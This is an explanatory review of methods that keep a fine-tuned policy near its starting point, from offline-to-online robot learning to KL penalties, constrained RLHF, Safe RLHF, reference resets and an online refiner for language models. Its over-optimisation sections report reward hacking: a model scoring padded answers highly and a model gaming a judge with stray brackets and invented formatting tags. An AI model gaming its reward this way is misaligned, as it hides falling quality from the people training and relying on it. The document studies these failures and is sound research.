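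Warm-up, calibration and a penalty on changes in the critic did not reliably stop the drop. Making more critic updates per environment step or changing the batch size, learning rates, network sizes or length of pretraining did not reliably stop it either. Tuning Cal-QL's pessimism helped in two mazes but not across tasks. Stronger critic penalties slowed changes in the critic, but the policies still collapsed.

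The cleanest test of the actor's KL penalty used kitchen-mixed, with the same fading pessimism in both versions. Performance fell by 57 points without the penalty and by 3 with it. In the first 30,000 steps, 44 per cent of the states the robot visited with the KL penalty were unusual compared with the dataset, against 77 per cent with a fading imitation penalty, which did not prevent the collapse. Cho and colleagues treat the link between unfamiliar states and the fall in performance as an association, since they did not show that unfamiliar states cause it.

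### ANCHOR on six tasks

The main comparison covers two large AntMaze datasets, two kitchen datasets, and two simulated-hand tasks (opening a door and turning a pen). Each method had five runs per task, all of which began with a 5,000-step warm-up and used no old data. WSRL's starting scores were within 9 points of the ANCHOR scores shown here.

| Task | ANCHOR's start | Fall, ANCHOR | Fall, WSRL | Final, ANCHOR | Final, WSRL |
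|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large-diverse | 33 | 10 | 7 | 97 | 68 |
| AntMaze large-play | 29 | 11 | 20 | 96 | 95 |
| Kitchen-partial | 70 | 6 | 68 | 100 | 93 |
| Kitchen-mixed | 47 | 3 | 42 | 81 | 72 |
| Door | 26 | 26 | 31 | 100 | 80 |
| Pen | 69 | 14 | 52 | 100 | 97 |
| Average | 46 | 12 | 37 | 96 | 84 |

Cal-QL fell by 35 points on average and finished at 69. IQL fell by less than Cal-QL or ANCHOR, 24 points on average, but it started at only 28 and finished at 19. On the door task, every method's score fell to zero at some point, including ANCHOR's, which later recovered.

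ANCHOR's kitchen results are weaker over the whole run. The 100,000-step window ends while the KL penalty still has three-eighths of its initial weight. Measured over all 400,000 steps, ANCHOR's fall is 15 points rather than 6 on kitchen-partial and 22 rather than 3 on kitchen-mixed, while WSRL's figures do not change. ANCHOR still falls much less than WSRL, but part of the fall it appears to prevent within the window happens later.

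Tuning may account for some of its lead. For each task, Cho and colleagues chose the best combination of three starting weights, three schedule lengths and two levels of pessimism, whereas most of the competitors used published settings. Testing all 18 combinations on a real robot, at 400,000 steps each, would take 7.2 million steps. However, moderate changes to the weight and schedule did not remove the benefit in three tasks.

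A second experiment used one setting for four other tasks, with policies that turn random noise into actions. The KL divergence has no convenient formula for these policies, so the penalty used the squared distance between the new and old actions. In a humanoid maze, the fall shrank from 71 to 19 points and final success rose from 25 to 92. Among the other three tasks, the fall shrank from 26 to 16 points in one and grew by 2 or 3 points in the other two.

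### Fixed, absent and fading penalties

A constant penalty suppressed the early collapse, and removing the penalty led to large drops. But the constant penalty often lowered final success, especially on AntMaze large-play and kitchen-mixed, where the starting policy succeeded less than half the time. Overall, the fading penalty gave the best combination of stability and final success.

An imitation penalty lowers the actor's objective when the actor gives recorded actions a low probability, so it requires the old data. In tests on kitchen-partial, a constant weight of 10 led to a final success rate of 57 and a fall of 22. When the same weight faded to zero, the final success rate was 99 and the fall was 11. On the pen task, the constant penalty led to a smaller fall than the fading one (7 against 15) but a lower final success rate (93 against 98).

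Fading doesn't help if the starting policy has little worth preserving. In *relocate*, where a hand must move an object, every method started near zero and stayed there. On kitchen-complete, which also started near zero, ANCHOR did well only with the KL penalty switched off. In a still larger maze, Cho and colleagues spread the penalty over the whole run, but the policy finished below its starting level. Keeping both the penalty and the pessimism at full strength raised the average during training but did not significantly improve the final result. The robot needed better exploration, which a penalty on change cannot provide.

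### A schedule instead of a multiplier

ANCHOR's penalty depends only on the number of steps, so it fades on schedule even if the policy has just got worse. A Lagrange multiplier, which ANCHOR does not use, would respond to the measured distance and hold it near a threshold τ. The engineer would then have to choose τ instead of β₀ and T, and perhaps raise τ during training, as O2SAC does.

Cho and colleagues did not compare a scheduled penalty weight with one set by dual ascent, and they suggest adaptive schedules as future work. A fair test would keep the reference policy and the critic's training the same and vary only how the weight is set. Until someone runs that test, ANCHOR's results support using a temporary penalty, but not choosing a schedule over dual ascent.

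*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives some evidence that the actual distance matters. On two robot-arm tasks with a KL limit of 0.1, its method kept the policy close to the limit. A version with a separate KL penalty drifted well above it and succeeded less often. This comparison does not include a fading penalty either.

Cho and colleagues tested a moving reference by adapting PROTO to start from CQL policies with ANCHOR's weights and schedules. In AntMaze large-play, PROTO did slightly better than ANCHOR, falling 7 points compared with 11. On the pen task it did much worse, falling 46 points compared with 14. PROTO also includes the penalty in the critic's target, so the two methods differ in more than the reference.

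### Automatic Jump-Start

Wang and colleagues limit how much of each episode the new policy controls, whereas ANCHOR limits how far the actor moves. They began by fine-tuning near-optimal policies with PEX, PROTO, and a version of SAC with ten critics. Each method lost performance in at least one of two environments. InAC, a method similar to SAC that avoids actions absent from the data, was much more stable but usually learned more slowly.

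Moving from a starting policy to a better one does not have to lower the average return along the way, because choosing one of the two at random for each episode gives an average return between theirs. Blending the two policies can give worse results. Wang and colleagues tested this by blending the starting policy with the final SAC policy. For policies trained on expert data, a 70–30 blend scored below 30, and the score approached its best level only when the final policy's share exceeded about 80 per cent.

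Jump-Start, an earlier method, combines the old and new policies within each episode. The old policy acts for the first h steps and the new one for the rest, much as in StepMix. At first h covers almost the whole episode, so the new policy acts only near the end, when its mistakes have little time to do damage. Google's *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (2022), which introduced Jump-Start, reports the early drop in a pretrained maze policy, which got worse as soon as it was paired with an untrained critic and did not recover.

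The original algorithm shortens h when recent returns come within a set tolerance of the previous best. Wang and colleagues found that good starting policies needed a smaller tolerance than mediocre ones. Performance fell severely with all twelve fixed schedules they tried.

Their own method, Automatic Jump-Start, replaces the tolerance with an estimate of the return:

1. Train a separate critic on the old data to estimate the offline policy's return from the starting states.
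2. Run an episode with the old policy for h steps and the new one for the rest. Update the new policy with SAC and the old one with InAC.
3. Update the separate critic and estimate the return of the combined policy.
4. If the estimate is at least as high as the original one, shorten h. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

Each reduction in h is twice the episode length divided by the planned number of episodes. With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, h shrinks by 4 steps at a time, so the new policy takes full control after 250 successful checks at the earliest.

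This amounts to enforcing a return constraint by choosing which policy acts, without a multiplier. The protection is incomplete because h never grows again after a bad update. The protection also depends on the accuracy of another critic.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with three datasets each and 15 runs per setting, without tuning. On average, it improved about as much as SAC, but its performance fell much less. Its performance fell slightly more than InAC's but also improved more. On HalfCheetah, the check adjusted to the quality of the starting policy. When the starting policy was near-optimal, the new policy controlled fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps, but when it was mediocre, the new policy's share grew quickly. Unlike ANCHOR, the method keeps the old data in its replay buffer.

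### When a tight constraint is worth its cost

A tight constraint suits a good starting policy, but the engineer should measure the policy's quality on the online task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compared policies that differed in how much they avoided uncertain predictions. The most cautious policy did best when the online task matched the training task, and the least cautious did best when the rewards and the environment's behaviour had changed.

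An unreliable critic is another reason to keep the constraint tight. The critic's estimates are a poor way to judge when this applies. When Li and colleagues used them to assign the regimes, accuracy fell from 71 to 51 per cent, and 30 per cent of predictions were in the wrong direction. Making the critic more pessimistic is no substitute for a constraint. When Wang and colleagues trained InAC policies with ten critics and used the lowest estimate, performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2d dropped quickly during fine-tuning and had not recovered after 700,000 steps.

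The acceptable early loss depends on how much harm a bad episode does. Suppose a loose constraint lets the score fall by 30 points for 10,000 steps but then produces a policy 20 points better than a tight one would. The gain makes up for the loss after another 15,000 steps. In a simulator, the loose constraint is an easy choice. But Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating system, where patients cannot be left cold while the controller learns to save energy. Slower learning is worth accepting in such cases, just as some extra regret is worth accepting for a strict baseline guarantee.

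Old data can make a looser constraint on the policy safer, especially if the data are better than the policy. In one of Li and colleagues' Inferior examples, fine-tuning without the old data raised the critic's error on those data above 1,000, and its estimates diverged. In a Superior example, the error peaked near 100 without divergence. But poor data can slow learning. Song and colleagues gave more weight to recorded episodes whose actions the current policy would be likely to take. Compared with sampling everything equally, this raised the average score from 18.8 to 32.0 with random data, but only from 97.5 to 100.3 with medium-expert data.

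A policy may learn slowly online because of long offline training rather than the constraint. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that online improvement shrank as offline training grew from 250,000 to 2 million steps. Policies trained offline for a million steps or more hardly improved online and had fewer active network units. Loosening the constraint would not reactivate the inactive units, but stopping offline training earlier might have kept them active.

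## Language models held to a reference model

Developers face the same trade-off between stability and learning when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one answer. The reference is usually the model as it was before this training.

The reward comes from either a learned model or a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly, which gives a verifiable reward.

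### The KL penalty and its target

In RLHF, developers typically subtract a penalty for departing from the reference. For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalised reward is

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The log ratio, averaged over the model's own answers, is the KL divergence D(π‖π_ref). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Small changes in token probabilities therefore add up over an answer. If each token of a 200-token answer is 1 per cent more probable than under the reference, the whole answer is 7.3 times as probable and its log ratio is 2. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1.

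The weight β was originally adjustable. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the controller from the first work to apply RLHF to language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. They chose a target for the KL divergence and updated β by

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target)/target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the update rule caps the relative error of 0.5 at 0.2 and raises β by 2 per cent. β therefore acts like a Lagrange multiplier on a distance constraint, except that each update multiplies β instead of adding to it. As a result, β never reaches zero, and doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Lambert notes that runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. Most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty.

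### The best policy for a fixed penalty

For a fixed β, the best policy has the same form as ANCHOR's, with the reward in place of the critic's estimate. For a given prompt, let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) cancels π_ref and leaves

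β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one plain, one thorough and one padded. Their true qualities are 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model gives them 1, 2 and 4 because it scores padding as if it were detail.

| β | Plain | Thorough | Padded | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
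|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.27 | 1.89 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.97 | 2.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 4.48 | 3.97 | 0.03 |

The average score rises in every row, while true quality improves slightly and then falls well below the reference's. A large enough β prevents the regression, but the engineer can't tell from the scores how large it has to be.

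### Over-optimisation and hidden regressions

This pattern is called over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the true objective improving and then worsening while training optimises a proxy for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive.

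The KL divergence is only a rough guide to when over-optimisation will begin. A summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the original model for the same amount of optimisation. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe or needlessly strict for another.

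A language model also has many skills, and a single average can hide the loss of some of them. According to Lambert, OpenAI kept some ordinary text prediction in the training objective for InstructGPT, one of its early models trained by RLHF, because scores on public language benchmarks had fallen.

Even within one benchmark, a model can improve on some questions while getting worse on others. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model on mathematics problems without a penalty and divided the test questions into five levels of difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest level and fell on the other four, for example from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest. Accuracy on every level was still higher than before training,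 so comparing the model with the original as a frozen reference would not have revealed the decline.

A requirement that a model not regress on any skill is hard to test. If an engineer tests 50 unrelated skills, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will appear to have regressed on at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. Constrained training usually covers only a few scores chosen in advance.

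### Stopping each score at a useful level

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores with a multiplier on each. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human judgement.

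They first maximised each score alone and recorded its "proxy point", the value beyond which the evaluation fell. The two scores were correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. They estimated the pair by fitting a surface to the data from all the runs. Their most successful method then solves

minimise D(π‖π_ref) subject to each score being equal to its proxy point

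This reverses the usual problem by making the distance from the reference the objective and the rewards the constraints. Because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier can be negative. It is positive when a score is too low and negative when the score is too high, in which case raising the score further lowers the model's reward.

This method and a variant that only required the scores to reach their proxy points both did better than PPO with fixed weights. They did so even with the researchers using as many runs to tune the fixed weights as to find the proxy points, ten in each case. The equality version also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Adding upper limits to the ordinary objective worked less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable optimisation.

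The method depends on good thresholds. Setting them 10 per cent too high or too low reduced the final evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues also built a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run, but it still requires running the true evaluation occasionally. An engineer who can do that could more simply stop training when the evaluation score falls, though different scores may stop being useful at different times.

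Moskovitz and colleagues passed the multipliers through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this left them high for too long after the model had met its constraints, and clips them instead.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, apply a multiplier to safety. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. A reward model learned the first kind of judgement, and a cost model learned the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Training then solves

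maximise average reward subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d sets the safety margin. Once the answers are safe enough, the multiplier falls, so training doesn't keep making the model more cautious at the expense of helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. By human judgement, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's Elo ratings, computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

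The multiplier can't explain all of the improvement, because each round also brought new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both by less than Safe RLHF did. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

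As in any CMDP, the constraint limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require that every answer be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. The cost model is also imperfect. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe.

### Later constrained methods

Several later methods change how the constraint works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses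 fixed weights for preferences and a multiplier for each firm requirement. Its convergence result covers the final policy, whereas the guarantees cited by Moskovitz and colleagues cover only averages over training.

A fixed KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the multiplier, as an entropy bonus did in the fast/slow problem. With a cost c(y), that policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β). In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, suppose the padded answer has a cost of 1 and the average cost is limited to 0.05. Setting λ to 1.55 lowers the share of padded answers from 54 to 5 per cent and raises true quality from 0.85 to 1.74, which is higher than any β in the table achieves alone. This works only if c is high for the padded answers that r scores too highly.

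*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses this kind of formula on about 74,000 training examples from a public safety dataset. The policy maximises a safety score while keeping a helpfulness score at or above −0.6473. The reference policy fell short of that minimum by 0.2394, and the trained policy by 0.0006. Training also improved the safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. On 7,000 test examples, the trained policy had no shortfall. The policy chose between only two candidate answers per prompt, which is much easier than writing an answer, and both scores were learned estimates.

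*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. The original model therefore remains available, but the answers produced this way can still be worse than its own.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the reference

All these methods are meant to keep the model near its starting point, but many developers of reasoning models do not share that goal. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do this with verifiable rewards. They often use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that has no critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. Some developers argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn this kind of reasoning, so penalising that movement limits what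 it can learn.

Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. But Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty. In Lambert's own work on TMax, an agent that operates a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

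Ackermann and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the answer depends on the reward. They trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics problems. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. For the other, a small language model with access to the correct answer judged correctness. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
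|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When fixed rules set the reward, the KL penalty did not help and slowed the smaller model. When a judge set the reward, the larger model lost almost all its ability without the penalty, because it learned to get high marks with tricks such as unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns. It penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference model, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, where the reward is more likely to be wrong. It could still lead the model to a broad peak where the reward is wrong.

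A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to the original. Lambert describes research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the original model because it trains on the model's own answers. In a navigation task with changed rules, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while training the model to imitate fixed examples lowered it to 1.3 per cent. The same line of research found that the loss of old skills closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, so the divergence is worth monitoring even in a run that doesn't penalise it.

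Long tasks with tools have shifted attention to the distance between the copy of the model that generates the data and the copy being trained. The first copy may be slightly out of date or run on different software. In TMax, instability grew when the agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Recent methods ignore tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. Like a trust region, this limits each update but not the total distance from the original model.

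### Resets

A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) supports this approach with results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models not already trained to reason. It also reports that even a small penalty slowed entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a narrow set of answers too early.

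Their β was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 subtracts just 0.01 from the objective. Even so, they report that the penalty came to dominate the objective as training continued. They therefore reset the reference and the optimiser's internal state whenever progress stalled or validation scores dropped. Over eight successive runs, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles.

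It is unclear how much the resets contributed to these gains, because the researchers also added data, penalised answers that never ended, and changed the number of answers per prompt between runs. When programming scores fell sharply late in the first run, a reset restored progress, but it changed the reference and the optimiser together.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets more directly, on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often a gold-standard reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a human-written one.

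| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reset reference | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets have the same effect as weakening the penalty. If training reaches the best policy in each round, i rounds with weight β end at the same policy as one round with weight β/i. In the three-answer example, one round at β = 1 raises the share of padded answers from 1 to 11 per cent. A second round, starting from the new reference, raises it to 54 per cent, as one round at β = 0.5 would. In the experiment, however, Ackermann and colleagues tried several fixed weights and none matched the resets.

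They attribute the difference to what happens late in each round, after the reward stops rising. The gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current answers, so the next round has a better starting point. But on general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference only with the smallest of three models, by 0.5 points, and lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points with the other two.

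A moving reference can also slow how quickly the model changes during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, which can teach a model to stop early and lose its ability to reason if it changes too fast. To prevent this, the paper penalizes divergence from a regularly refreshed reference.

### The online refiner

A method from March 2026 keeps the original model as a reference and uses it to correct answers. After the model in training writes an answer, the reference model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to copy whatever is correct and fix only the errors. Training then adds a supervised loss, with weight η, that makes the corrected answer more probable. Unlike a KL penalty, the correction is meant to apply only when an answer contains an error.

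A filter enforces this by discarding every correction whose reward is no higher than the original answer's. In the programming experiments, a program that fails to compile scores −1, one that crashes scores −0.6, and any other program scores −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests it passes. A program that passes half its tests scores 0.35. A corrected version that passes them all scores 1 and becomes a training target. If the reference copies a perfect program unchanged, the reward is no higher, so the filter discards the copy and the constraint has no effect.

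The constraint therefore weakens as the model improves and strengthens again if its answers get worse. The share of answers that the refiner could improve fell during training, but its developers report that the corrections still helped when that share was below 10 per cent. Without the filter, some corrections made answers worse, more often as the model became better than the refiner. A large η raised the reward quickly at first but made the answers less varied, which limited the final reward.

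In dialogue, training with the refiner earned more reward than training with a KL penalty or no constraint, and it remained stable even when the model had moved far from the reference. When an answer about the history of the Oxford dictionary broke off mid-sentence, the refiner kept only its complete first sentence. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, both the trained model and the reference said the tortoise, but the reference corrected this to the hare when it was editing. It left unchanged a doubtful claim that a honey mushroom had been found in space debris, and an editor with the reference's knowledge can't be expected to catch every false statement.

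The setup of the dialogue comparison somewhat favoured the refiner. The researchers deliberately raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty at that rate and used the same settings for the refiner. A KL penalty might have done better with a lower learning rate. Higher reward also doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because the filter uses the same reward as training, so it would accept a "correction" that exploits errors in that reward.

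For programming, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and compared the refiner with DAPO, a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
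| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| Online refiner | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

The refiner did better on all four benchmarks, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) lists 70.7 per cent on HumanEval for the same untrained model. The test set-up must account for much of that gap, and some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the format the tests required.

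Writing the corrections lengthened training by 48 per cent, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. Both methods received the same number of updates, so the comparison does not show how DAPO would have performed with the extra time.
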